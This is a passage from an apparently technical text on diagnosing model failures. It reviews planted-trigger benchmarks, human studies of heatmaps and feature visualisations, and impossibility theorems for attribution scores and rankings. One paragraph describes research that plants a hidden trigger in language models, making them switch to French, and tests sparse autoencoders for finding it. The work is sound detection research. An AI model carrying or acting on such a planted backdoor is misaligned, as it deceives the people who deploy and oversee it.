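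A competition the next year produced better results. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that one entry set a new record on the 12 original triggers, although entries still failed on style triggers. Entrants also had to identify four secret triggers, all natural objects, by any method. Two of the five entries named all four, two named three and one named only one.

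Both entries that found all four secret triggers compared the altered network with an unaltered one. One used CLIP to turn words into directions in the network's activations, then listed the words that the altered network was more sensitive to. The other trained an image generator to produce patches that fool the altered network, and examined how that network's predictions differed from those of an unaltered one. Engineers who have adapted a public model to their own task could try the same comparison with the original, although it would not reveal a fault that the original already had.

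### Planted faults in newer tests

In *Post Hoc Explanations*, the signal marked a single class. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) also included a very small number of pictures in which the signal went with the wrong answer. In one task, a network had to tell whether a person in a photograph was smiling. A watermark was clearly visible in 98% of the smiling pictures and faint in 98% of the others. In other tasks, the signal was the brightness of the background, the person's gender or the colouring that a hospital's equipment gives to tissue samples.

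Each of these datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images. A network that used only the watermark would classify 98% of the validation images correctly, making two errors in each direction. On a balanced test set, it would be right half the time. Four errors are far too few for any of the error analyses described so far, so an engineer might turn to heatmaps.

Delzer and Bender used spectral relevance analysis, the clustering method that found the source tag on horse photographs, to identify the exceptions, which made up eight of the 400 training images in each class. They report that it worked poorly with such small groups and with complex features. Gender was especially difficult because a network can predict it from hair, make-up or the shape of the chin, so the heatmaps form no clear clusters.

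The most consistent method in the study makes a small, realistic change to a photograph that switches a smile detector's answer, instead of scoring pixels. If the mouth stays the same and the watermark becomes more visible, the altered photograph exposes the fault. The method then adds that photograph to the training data with its original label. Somebody has to judge whether the person is now smiling, and in experiments a model without the fault can do this. Having such a model makes the task easier than it is for most engineers, but the judge doesn't need to know about the watermark in advance.

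Another way to test an explanation is to plant the same fault at different strengths. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) does this with a patch in small photographs. Its method looks for the training images that most harmed a prediction and marks the pixels responsible. As more of the training images carried the patch, more of the marked pixels fell inside it. However, the test images also contained the patch, so this is again the easier case, in which the signal is known.

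*Hide and Seek* (2026) varied the strength of a shortcut from 0 to 100% and examined scores for real concepts. These scores should fall as the network comes to depend on the shortcut. One method explains a classifier by fitting a substitute that works through named concepts. When one version of this method was tested on photographs of faces, the scores tended to rise instead, with a correlation of −0.84 where a good method would have a strong positive one. This was mainly because the scores jumped at 100%, where the classifier had stopped working on clean images and the substitute's weights became arbitrarily large. The method may be less misleading for milder shortcuts, but an engineer wouldn't know how strong the shortcut was.

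Few of these tests require a description in words, which a failure condition needs. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports an exception. Five spurious correlations were planted in sound recordings, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The method looks for concepts that recur in explanations of the classifier's decisions over time. It named three of the shortcuts clearly. For the fourth, it reported a continuous sound when the true cause was wind. That name is correct but too broad, and an engineer who followed it might collect recordings of engines and fans and miss the problem. The method raised no false alarms for classifiers that had not learned a shortcut. Five planted correlations are too few to estimate a success rate.

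For language models, much of the recent work uses sparse autoencoders. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that these autoencoders show promise when the spurious feature is simple, but often find nothing on data unlike the training data. *LLM Forensics* (2026) tests sparse autoencoders on models with a planted trigger that makes the model continue a text in French instead of English. The researchers scored each sparse feature by how much it contributed to the choice of French, then changed features directly to see whether the behaviour changed.

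The two tests can disagree, especially in a model's last layers. In one late layer, three features were among the 20 highest-scoring for 92%, 92% and 68% of the prompts. The paper uses this layer to illustrate that a feature can score highly because it helps produce French words, even when changing it does not control the planted behaviour. A description such as "fails when the French feature is active" could then fit nearly every failure but give a result of the fault instead of its trigger.

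## Whether people can read the features and judge the model

Most methods for finding failure conditions give a person pictures to interpret. That person may have to do three things. In the purse example, an engineer first describes the feature that Barlow found, for example as "a buckle". The engineer may then have to predict which of two new photographs activates that feature more. Finally, somebody has to judge whether a classifier that relies on buckles is fit for use.

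People can do well at describing a feature, predicting when it activates or judging the model, and still do badly at the other two. If a feature responds to any shiny metal, someone could easily describe it as "a buckle" and then wrongly predict that it won't activate on a purse with a metal zip. Someone who predicts the feature perfectly may still approve a bad classifier, because knowing what activates a feature doesn't tell them how many of the classifier's errors depend on it.

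### Describing a feature

Singla and colleagues asked crowd workers to describe Barlow's features. They chose 120 groups of images, half grouped by label and half by prediction, from classes on which the robust network had high, medium or low error rates. For each group they took the ten features with the highest mutual information with failure, which made 1,200 visualisations. Five workers examined nearly every visualisation, and 312 workers gave 5,971 answers. The workers wrote a short and a long description of each feature, then rated how easy it was to describe and how confident they felt.

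For more than 800 of the 1,200 features, the average ratings for ease and confidence were both above 3, presumably on a five-point scale. When workers said which view had helped most, 43% of their answers were for the heatmaps, 18% for the images altered to amplify the feature, 32% for both and 7% for neither. These shares add up to 100%, so workers apparently could not choose the plain photographs, the third view on the page.

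People may find a feature easy to describe and still give five different descriptions of it. Singla and colleagues list ten examples, five that workers found easy and five they found difficult. To measure agreement, they averaged the word vectors in each description and compared the directions of these averages, with a score of 1 meaning the same direction. The table shows six of the ten examples.

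| Class under analysis | Workers found it | Short descriptions from different workers | Agreement between long descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse | Easy | Plant; colourful flowers; leafy greens; bunch of plants; plant | 0.54 |
| Scuba diver | Easy | Tube or human; glowing faces; black; monkey-like; square face | 0.38 |
| Garden spider | Easy | Branching forms; shoes; body of creature; exotic arachnid; black colour | 0.32 |
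| Goldfinch | Difficult | Flying yellow being; rock; yellow spot; circular feathered body | 0.40 |
| Rock beauty (a fish) | Difficult | Edge; cave; arrow shaped; rectangle | 0.49 |
| White shark | Difficult | Structure; high contrast lines; psychedelic colours; triangle | 0.34 |

Across all ten examples, the long descriptions agree equally well for the easy and the difficult features, averaging 0.42 in each group. Ten examples are too few for a firm conclusion, and the measure is crude, since "edge" and "rectangle" may count as similar. But an engineer who asked only one worker about the garden spider feature could have ended up with "no shoes" as the condition.

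### Fourteen practitioners

Singla and colleagues also interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who had applied machine learning to images. Each spent an hour using Barlow, imagining that their team was about to deploy the robust network. They examined two groups of images, with a small decision tree for each, and could see the error rate, coverage, images and visualised feature at every node. The first group came from five that the researchers picked because crowd workers found the features easy to describe. The second group was chosen at random.

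All 14 participants could describe the features of at least one group, and ten could describe both. The other four had trouble with one group for one or both of two reasons: some features combined several things, such as sky and wires, and participants couldn't always tell how a feature's value related to what they saw in the picture and wanted more than five examples. The paper doesn't report which group caused the trouble. If it was always the random one, only ten of 14 people could describe a typical group, which is less impressive than "all participants".

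The practitioners also suggested fixes for the errors. One noticed a feature that looked like a hair detector and said the model shouldn't use it to recognise seat belts. Another treated the description as a hypothesis and wanted to check whether most of the tiger cats in the training data had a green background and, if so, to add more varied photographs. Collecting data was the most popular remedy. Most participants were enthusiastic about the tool.

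Neither study tested whether the descriptions of the model were correct. Nobody checked a worker's description, such as "leafy greens", against the feature's values on new photographs, and nobody carried out the repairs the practitioners suggested. The interviews had no comparison group, so we don't know what the same people would have found by looking through the misclassified images for an hour.

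The more recent *DEXTER* (2025) has a similar gap. Its method uses an image generator to visualise what a classifier responds to, and 100 crowd workers judged how well the resulting pictures matched the parts of images that the classifier attended to. A match shows that the two explanations agree, but not that a person who has seen them can predict what the classifier will do next.

### Predicting which photograph activates a feature

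Predictions are easier to score because they have a right answer. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could predict which images activate a unit, using units from many layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. A participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. The participant then had to choose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, strongly activated the unit.

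In some trials the reference images were built by optimisation, using the method from *Feature Visualization*. In others they were real photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline. In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with photographs. Guessing would give 50%, and they scored close to that without any references. If they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer in about 64% of trials with optimised images and 84% with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs and answered nearly four seconds faster.

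In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was even larger, with 72% accuracy for optimised images and 91% for photographs. When people saw only one reference image, accuracy fell to about 65% for optimised images and 73% for photographs. People who knew about neural networks did no better than those who didn't. Results were slightly better for units that looked especially easy to interpret than for random ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

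One objection is that real photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are also real photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. This is a good reply for failure conditions, because they describe the photographs a model will be given in use. An engineer using a tool like Barlow should therefore look at the real photographs first.

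The experiment also suggests that such tools could be improved by showing the least activating images as well as the most activating ones. Doing so tended to raise accuracy, and three participants said the least activating images were important to their decisions. Barlow could add the images with the lowest values of a feature to its visualisations with almost no extra work.

However, 92% is close to the best that people could do, because the researchers made the task as easy as possible and took the test photographs from the two ends of the unit's range. Barlow's purse rule splits the photographs near the middle, with 47% of them below the threshold. Many purses must lie close to the threshold, and people would probably find those much harder to sort.

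### Predicting what happens when part of the image is covered

A person can pass this test without knowing what the unit responds to. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes and all the reference photographs show dogs. A participant who thinks it responds to fur will still choose the photograph of a dog. To tell such explanations apart, researchers have to change part of a picture and leave the rest alone.

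Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) ran this test in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different place. One patch was placed to lower the activation as much as possible, and the other to keep it as high as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit strongly. For example, someone who knows that a unit responds to eyes should choose the copy where the eyes are visible.

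The researchers recruited 50 crowd workers for each of five conditions: optimised images, photographs, a mixture of the two, photographs with everything but the most important patch blurred, and no references. The table compares the main results with those of the earlier experiment.

| Reference images | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised images | 82% | 67% |
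| Real photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |

The large advantage of real photographs disappeared, and all types of reference image worked about equally well. They raised accuracy by only about seven points over no references. Without any information about the unit, a program would score 63% by always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered, or by always choosing the copy whose patch hid the least varied part of the picture, such as blue sky.

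Carelessness is unlikely to explain the workers' results. They had to pass several checks, and the two lead researchers, who took the test themselves, did only one to six points better. The test itself may have added to the difficulty, since a fixed square can't always cover a feature cleanly. In some pairs the two activations were also close together, and accuracy tended to rise when they were further apart. Even so, Zimmermann and colleagues found no evidence that optimised images give people a better causal understanding than ordinary photographs, although the main supposed advantage of optimised images is that they isolate the cause.

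If a model fails on "purses without a visible buckle", an engineer might predict that painting a buckle onto a misclassified purse would correct the error. These participants made the same kind of prediction, and visualisations helped them only slightly, so it is safer to make the change and run the model.

The 60% score without references also shows how much ordinary intuition can help people when the task involves pictures. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) raises this as a general problem with earlier studies, because people can use what they already know about images to make up for a poor explanation. It reports that wrong explanations made people less accurate in some experiments, especially non-experts, while other experiments, on several image tasks, found no clear link between an explanation's correctness score and how well people predicted the model's behaviour.

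Both experiments with InceptionV1 are about a unit's activation, not a model's mistakes. In Casper and colleagues' benchmark of planted triggers, people came closer to describing a fault, but they knew there was a trigger to find and chose from a list of eight options.

### Deciding whether to deploy a model

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* distinguishes trusting a model from understanding it, and notes that people may trust a system more after seeing an explanation even if they don't understand how the system works. To learn whether explanations lead to good decisions, researchers have to show people both sound and faulty models.

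Adebayo and colleagues tested this with 200 people and classifiers of dog breeds, some of which relied on a planted signal. They randomly split the participants into two groups and warned only one about possible spurious signals. Participants saw the predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

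| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When participants were not warned, each of the three kinds of explanation lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, and the researchers mark every drop as statistically significant. They still conclude that these participants did not reject the model, because 3 is the middle of the scale. The typical participant went from recommending the model to being undecided. Only the concept scores combined with a warning lowered the median to 2, on the rejection side of the scale.

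This conclusion is right about rejection, but it understates how useful the heatmaps and concept scores were. Unwarned people who saw either gave the faulty model a lower median rating than the normal one, while those who saw only predictions rated the two equally. In a company, an undecided reviewer might ask for more tests, which could be enough to find the fault. The influential training images were less useful because unwarned participants who saw them became more doubtful about both models, and gave the normal model a 3 as well.

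A one-point difference is weak evidence, though, because a median on a five-point scale can move by a whole point when a few people change their answers. Among participants who had been told to look for spurious signals but saw only predictions, the faulty model got a 4 and the normal one a 3, so they rated the model with the spurious signal higher. A low rating also doesn't show that the participant had found the right fault. Participants gave reasons for their decisions, but the published medians don't show how many named the planted signal.

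Concept scores may have worked best because each score is labelled with the name of a concept. With a heatmap over the corner of a picture, the reader has to work out what is there and whether it matters. A high score next to the name of a spurious signal needs much less interpretation, especially after a warning.

These results look much worse than those of the wolf and snow experiment, in which most of the students who had trusted the classifier no longer did after seeing LIME's explanations. But those students had all studied machine learning, whereas 52 of the 200 participants here were unfamiliar with it and only 51 described themselves as researchers or practitioners. The students' examples also included two mistakes that made the fault visible, and an engineer who has not yet found such mistakes would have more trouble detecting a fault.

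Better heatmaps might not be enough to solve this problem. Adebayo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked for mistakes made by a linear model of house prices. The participants could see the model's coefficients, which describe it exactly, but still found it difficult to debug.

### Clinicians shown a biased model

A doctor usually uses a model for one patient at a time and has to decide whether to follow its advice. In a randomised experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues studied this situation with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they assessed pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease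 as possible causes.

The clinicians had no AI advice on the first two cases, and their accuracy was 73%. In six others they saw a model's predictions, and about half also saw heatmaps over the X-rays. Some of the models were deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs.

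| Model shown | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy from 73% to about 62%, and the heatmaps recovered 2.2 of the 11.3 points lost. The heatmaps also added 1.5 points when the model was sound, so there is little sign that they helped clinicians notice the bias in particular. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had thought the explanations were obvious, because the model was using only areas unrelated to the illness, and had expected clinicians to stop relying on it.

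A heatmap over the collar bones and spine may have been a less obvious clue than it seemed. To find the fault, a clinician had to notice that the lungs were not highlighted, realise that bones reveal age, and conclude that the model was using age instead of signs of disease. The model fails for patients aged 80 or over who do not have pneumonia. Nobody can establish that from one X-ray, and each clinician saw only six cases with a model's advice. A table of error rates by age would have shown the hospital this fault before any clinician used the model.

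The study was an online survey, so the clinicians were not treating real patients, and they were younger than average. They had to diagnose the patients in the survey and were not asked to approve or reject the model. But hospitals would use such heatmaps in a similar way, and the study is strong evidence against relying on individual doctors to catch a biased model by looking at its heatmaps.

### Evidence from newer studies

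Research on explanations still rarely tests them with people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found only 128 papers that did so, 0.70% of those it surveyed. The problem is slightly less severe than the title suggests, because only 1.39% of the papers made a claim about human explainability, and about half of these tested it. The quality of the tests is a more serious problem. Many only asked participants whether they found something explainable, or compared a new method with an obviously bad alternative.

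The studies of doctors mostly agree with the older results. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% when SmoothGrad heatmaps were added. The increase from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. As in the *JAMA* study with the standard model, most of the benefit came from the prediction. In another study in the review, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM heatmaps as easy to understand and trustworthy, but this was only a survey, and clinicians could rate heatmaps highly even if they added almost nothing to accuracy.

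One result in the review suggests that counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the model to give another answer, may work better. In a randomised study of 118 people, those who saw counterfactuals scored significantly higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction than those who saw LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation. This fits Delzer and Bender's finding that realistic changes to a photograph were the most consistent way to expose a planted watermark. But the 118 participants were not medical experts, and higher trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable.

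Newer experiments have also improved on the older designs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment with 242 people that again used a biased classifier of huskies and wolves but, unlike the original, compared separate groups. Participants learned to predict the classifier's answers with an explanation, with no explanation, or with a map of whatever stands out in the picture, computed without using the classifier. Nobody saw explanations during the tests, so participants had to apply what they had learned. If this map helped as much as the real explanation, the benefit would come from drawing attention to the picture.

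*Conversational Explanations* (2025) tests how well people judge models by asking them to choose which of several will be most accurate on new data. Participants see explanations from LIME, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients or SHAP and can ask questions about them. The researchers score the choices against the correct answer and record participants' impressions separately, so that satisfaction isn't mistaken for understanding. Choosing between models is easier than deciding whether a single model is good enough, because people can pick whichever seems least suspicious.

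Recent work on debugging has moved towards repair. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants mark the concepts a model should stop using. For one type of model they see the image patches that most activate each concept, and for another they read a list of names, to which the researchers added some potentially spurious candidates. The instructions explain the wolf and snow example and ask participants to find spurious concepts. Adebayo and colleagues had their one clear success under the same condition, when participants were warned and saw named concepts. This is a sensible way to use people's knowledge once an engineer suspects a fault, but it doesn't test whether someone without that suspicion would notice one, so the older finding about unwarned participants still stands.

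## What can be proved about attributions and visualisations

If two models behave differently but have the same explanation, nobody can tell them apart from the explanation alone. More training or time might have helped the people in these studies judge the models better, but it would not help in this case. Researchers have proved that this case occurs with Shapley values and with optimised images. A related proof shows that if retraining a model sometimes reverses the order of two features, no fixed ranking of them can be right for every retrained version.

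### The same score for opposite behaviour

Suppose a model has one input, x, which is equally likely to have any value from −1 to 1. An engineer wants to know whether raising x slightly from 0.5 would raise the output. Because x is the only feature, its Shapley value is the output at 0.5 minus the average output. The table gives this value for four possible models.

| Model | Average output | Output at x = 0.5 | Shapley value | If x rises slightly |
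|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Output rises |
| 1 − x when x is 0 or more, otherwise −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Output falls |
| 0.5 when x is 0 or more, otherwise −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No change |
| The absolute value of x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Output rises |

The formula 1 − x averages 0.5 over the positive values of x, which cancels the −0.5 over the negative ones. A Shapley value of 0.5 can therefore occur whether the output rises, falls or stays the same. A Shapley value of zero doesn't mean the model ignores x either, as the last row shows.

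Each of these scores correctly gives the distance between this output and the average one. But the average depends on what the model does over the whole range of x, and the engineer asked only about values near 0.5.

### The theorem on complete and linear methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the same problem affects every attribution method with two properties. A method is complete if the scores φ of all the features add up to the difference between the output and the average output over some reference data:

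φ₁ + φ₂ + … = f(x) − average of f.

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone:

if f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, then φ₁ for f equals φ₁ for f₁.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Because of linearity, the example extends to models with many features. For instance, if we add 3z, where z is a second input, to each of the first two models in the table, the score of x stays at 0.5 in both.

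The theorem imagines a reader who sees only the scores and has to choose between two possible behaviours of the model near the current value of one feature, such as "rises" and "falls". Specificity is the reader's chance of accepting "rises" when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when "falls" is true, each taken for the least favourable model. For any rule the reader might follow,

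specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin already achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rises" achieves 1 + 0, so the scores are not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof needs the reference data to include values outside the neighbourhood in question. It also needs a class of models flexible enough to bend freely outside that neighbourhood, which includes neural networks of moderate size. Given any behaviour near x, one can then change the function further away until the average, and with it the score, has whatever value one likes. (A network with a continuous output can replace the jumps in the table with steep slopes.)

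### How much this matters for trained models

A guarantee has to cover even the least favourable model, which training may rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied the average case. One family of models they considered is the curves axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. If the reference inputs average zero and xⁿ averages between 0.5 and 1, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction at x = 1 for between a quarter and a half of the curves.

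They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test examples per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the model responded. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test, both at giving the direction of the effect and at identifying the features the model was most sensitive to. On tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

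The results for tables are more relevant here because the image tests treated a single pixel as a feature, and engineers don't write failure conditions about a 10% change to one pixel. The image tests are weak evidence of whether a heatmap can locate a buckle, which covers many pixels and changes a lot when someone hides it.

The gradient does better on some of these questions because it uses only the model's behaviour near x. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always detect whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. Shapley values can also become more useful when the reference data are closer to x. If the reference is the single point x = 0.4, the first model in the table gets a score of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and the second gets 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the signs now differ as they should. This is one reason Sarpong and Commey want every study to report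 its reference. In their 2026 survey, they trace several known failures of attribution, including sensitivity to the reference and disagreement between methods, to assumptions that users leave unstated.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. For example, an engineer can check whether the output falls when x goes from 0.5 to 0.6 by computing both outputs.

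Checking a whole range of values takes more runs. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether any small change to a feature moves the output noticeably. If the output can't change faster than some known rate, a noticeable effect has to extend over a certain share s of the range, so random tries will eventually find it. The chance of finding it in n tries is at least

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

With s = 20%, 11 tries give a 91% chance. The number of tries needed rises steeply when several features can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that for ten pixels where a watermark might appear, it takes about 20,000 runs to detect a 1% change in output more than 90% of the time. That many runs is feasible for most image classifiers, but a ten-pixel watermark is very small.

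The theorem rules out some common inferences about failure conditions from Shapley values alone. One is that a feature with a score near zero has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that drew this conclusion about the criteria for admitting patients. Another is that changing a feature with a high score would correct the error. This inference can fail even when the scores are computed for the loss instead of the prediction. For example, adding 1 to the first two models in the table makes both non-negative, so both could be losses. The score of x is still 0.5 in each, but raising x increases one loss and decreases the other.

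The theorem doesn't affect error rates obtained by counting, or interventions that query the model directly, such as DeGrave and colleagues' swapping of markers between X-rays. A high attribution score can still suggest which query to try first.

### Rankings that change after retraining

Attribution scores often reach an engineer as a ranking, with the most important feature at the top. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when two features are correlated, a ranking cannot in general have all three of these properties:

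- **Faithful:** it puts one feature above another whenever the model's own attribution scores do.
- **Stable:** it stays the same when someone retrains the model with a different random seed.
- **Complete:** it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

"Faithful" here only means agreeing with the attribution scores, which may themselves be misleading. "Complete" has a different meaning than in the previous theorem, where it meant that the scores add up.

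The proof is by contradiction. Suppose training can produce two equally good credit models, one in which income scores higher than the debt-to-income ratio and one in which it scores lower. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, say income above the debt-to-income ratio. A stable ranking then keeps that order for both models. But a ranking faithful to the second model must put the debt-to-income ratio above income, so no ranking can meet all three requirements.

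Caraker and colleagues have checked the proof by computer, and there is no doubt that it is correct. Most of the substance is in its assumption, though, which is that retraining can reverse the order. Correlation makes a reversal possible because either feature can do much of the other's work, but the two features also need to be about equally important. If the average gap between their scores is Δ, and the gap varies between retrained models with a standard deviation of σ, the chance that a given model reverses the usual order is roughly

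Φ(−Δ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 50% for no gap, 16% for a gap of one standard deviation and 2% for a gap of two.

### How often the order changes

Caraker and colleagues illustrate their result with the credit example, suggesting that income could come first in about half of 20 retrained models and the debt ratio in the other half. These figures are illustrative. When they tested the pair on synthetic data with a correlation of 0.99, the order changed only 8% of the time. In real data from the lender Lending Club, they found three correlated pairs of features, and none was unstable. For example, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important.

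Other cases are closer to a coin toss. In a standard breast cancer dataset, two measures of cell nucleus size have a correlation of 0.98, and their order changed in 48% of comparisons. Across 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets, the formula was accurate when the gap was at least half a standard deviation. For the 674 pairs with smaller gaps, it predicted a reversal rate of 40%, but the actual rate was only 18%. The paper's claim that ranking correlated features "reduces to a coin flip" is therefore too strong for most such pairs.

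To see how common the problem is, the researchers trained 20 models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10% of the models. By this definition, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable.

The paper's introduction describes this as the most important feature changing in 68% of datasets, but the survey didn't measure that. A dataset counts even if its only unstable pair is near the bottom of the ranking. This helps explain why the share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for larger ones, which have many more pairs.

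Caraker and colleagues call 68% conservative because 20 models can easily miss an unstable pair. But using so few models can also produce false alarms. They calculate that a pair with a true reversal rate of only 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. If a dataset has 20 such pairs and they are independent, the chance that at least one crosses it is 79%. The survey shows that unstable pairs are common, but the exact percentage depends heavily on how instability is defined.

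Reversals can also matter for individual people. In a simulation with five correlated measures of income, for 43% of 6,602 rejected loan applicants, at least one of 25 retrained models gave a different main reason for the rejection. The researchers built the data to have this correlation, so the figure isn't an estimate for real lenders.

### Averaging over models

The proposed remedy is to train several models with different seeds and average their attribution scores. Equally important features then have nearly equal averages, and two features are treated as tied unless the gap between their averages is larger than chance would explain. The resulting ranking is more stable but no longer complete. In synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models cut the rate of reversals from 18.7% to 3.7%.

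The number of models needed to keep reversals below 5% is about

2.71 × σ² / Δ².

A gap of half a standard deviation requires 11 models. The gap between the two measures of cell nuclei is about 0.15 standard deviations, which requires about 120 models. The researchers report that reversals for this pair fell from 45% with one model to 30% with 25 and to zero with 50. But they had only 50 models in total, so reversals probably fell to zero because every average of 50 used the same models.

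An average over 25 models describes what the training procedure tends to produce. An engineer investigating the errors of one deployed model needs to know what that model does, and its attribution scores don't change unless someone retrains it. Caraker and colleagues accept this, and for debugging they suggest reporting the single model's scores with a warning that the ranking of features may change if the model is retrained.

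### Choosing between two correlated features

A failure condition often mentions only one of two correlated features. An engineer might write "the model fails on applicants with low incomes" because income came first in the ranking. If retraining could reverse the ranking, the theorem implies that the ranking alone can't justify choosing income over the other feature. The theorem doesn't affect the accuracy of the measured error rate for low incomes.

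Counting can often settle which feature belongs in the condition. Suppose a model makes 150 errors on 1,000 applicants, a base error rate of 15%:

| Group | Applicants | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt ratio | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| Low income, low debt ratio | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| High income, high debt ratio | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| High income, low debt ratio | 400 | 20 | 5% |

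"High debt ratio" is a better condition than "low income" on both measures, with an error rate of 25% and an error coverage of 83%. "Low income" also looks good when considered alone, with an error rate of 21% and an error coverage of 70%, but income makes no difference within each level of debt. We can see this from the applicants with low income and low debt and those with high income and high debt, although these two groups contain only a fifth of all applicants.

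With a correlation of 0.98, these two groups may be almost empty. If they are, the data can't show which feature goes with the errors, so the condition should name both, for example "low income and a high debt ratio, which nearly always occur together". The engineer can still change one input at a time to find out which the deployed model uses. If the company retrains the model, someone should repeat the count and the queries.

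### What a maximum reveals about the rest of a function

Feature visualisation has a similar limit. An engineer who names a learned feature from an optimised image is predicting from the feature's maximum how it will respond to other images. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined when such predictions can be guaranteed.

Their theorem assumes the reader has more information than a visualisation usually provides: the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, and the exact values of both. A reader who ignored these two inputs and always predicted the midpoint between the two values would never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that for neural networks in general, no way of using the two inputs guarantees a smaller error. For any rule the reader follows, there is a network with the same two extreme inputs and values for which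 the rule is wrong by at least half the range.

An example with two units shows why. Each has a single input between 0 and 1, and an activation of 0 at the lowest input and 1 at the highest, so their visualisations are identical. The first unit stays near 0 until the input almost reaches 1, while the second rises to nearly 1 straight away and stays there. At an input of 0.5, the first is almost inactive and the second is almost fully active. A second theorem in the paper shows that the reader can't even tell from the visualisations whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

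Both of these units only rise as their input grows, so knowing that a unit never falls doesn't help. Knowing that a unit is linear doesn't help either if it has more than one input. Suppose a linear unit has two inputs between 0 and 1, and its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0 and 1 when both are 1. Its weights add up to 1, but they could be 0.9 and 0.1 or the reverse, so the activation when the first input is 1 and the second is 0 could be 0.9 or 0.1. Of the types of function that Geirhos and colleagues examined, only constant functions and linear functions of a single input allow exact prediction. If a function can't change quickly, and the reader knows the limit on its rate of change, the reader may at least be able to tell which extreme a value is closer to.

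Like the theorem on Shapley values, this result concerns guarantees for the worst-case function. Borowski and colleagues' experiments suggest that ordinary training may produce units that are much easier to predict, at least for photographs with extreme activations. The result casts doubt on the name "no visible buckle" in Barlow's purse rule, but not on the error rate of 41.79%, which doesn't depend on any optimised image.

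Real photographs with the highest activations have the same limit, because they also cover only one end of the range. An engineer can avoid it by looking at photographs on both sides of the rule's threshold and counting how many fit the proposed name.

### Whether optimised images take the same path

Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether a network processes optimised images the same way it processes photographs. They visualised the last-layer units of Inception-V1, each of which stands for a known class. If the image for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

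For each layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations that two images produced. They then rescaled it:

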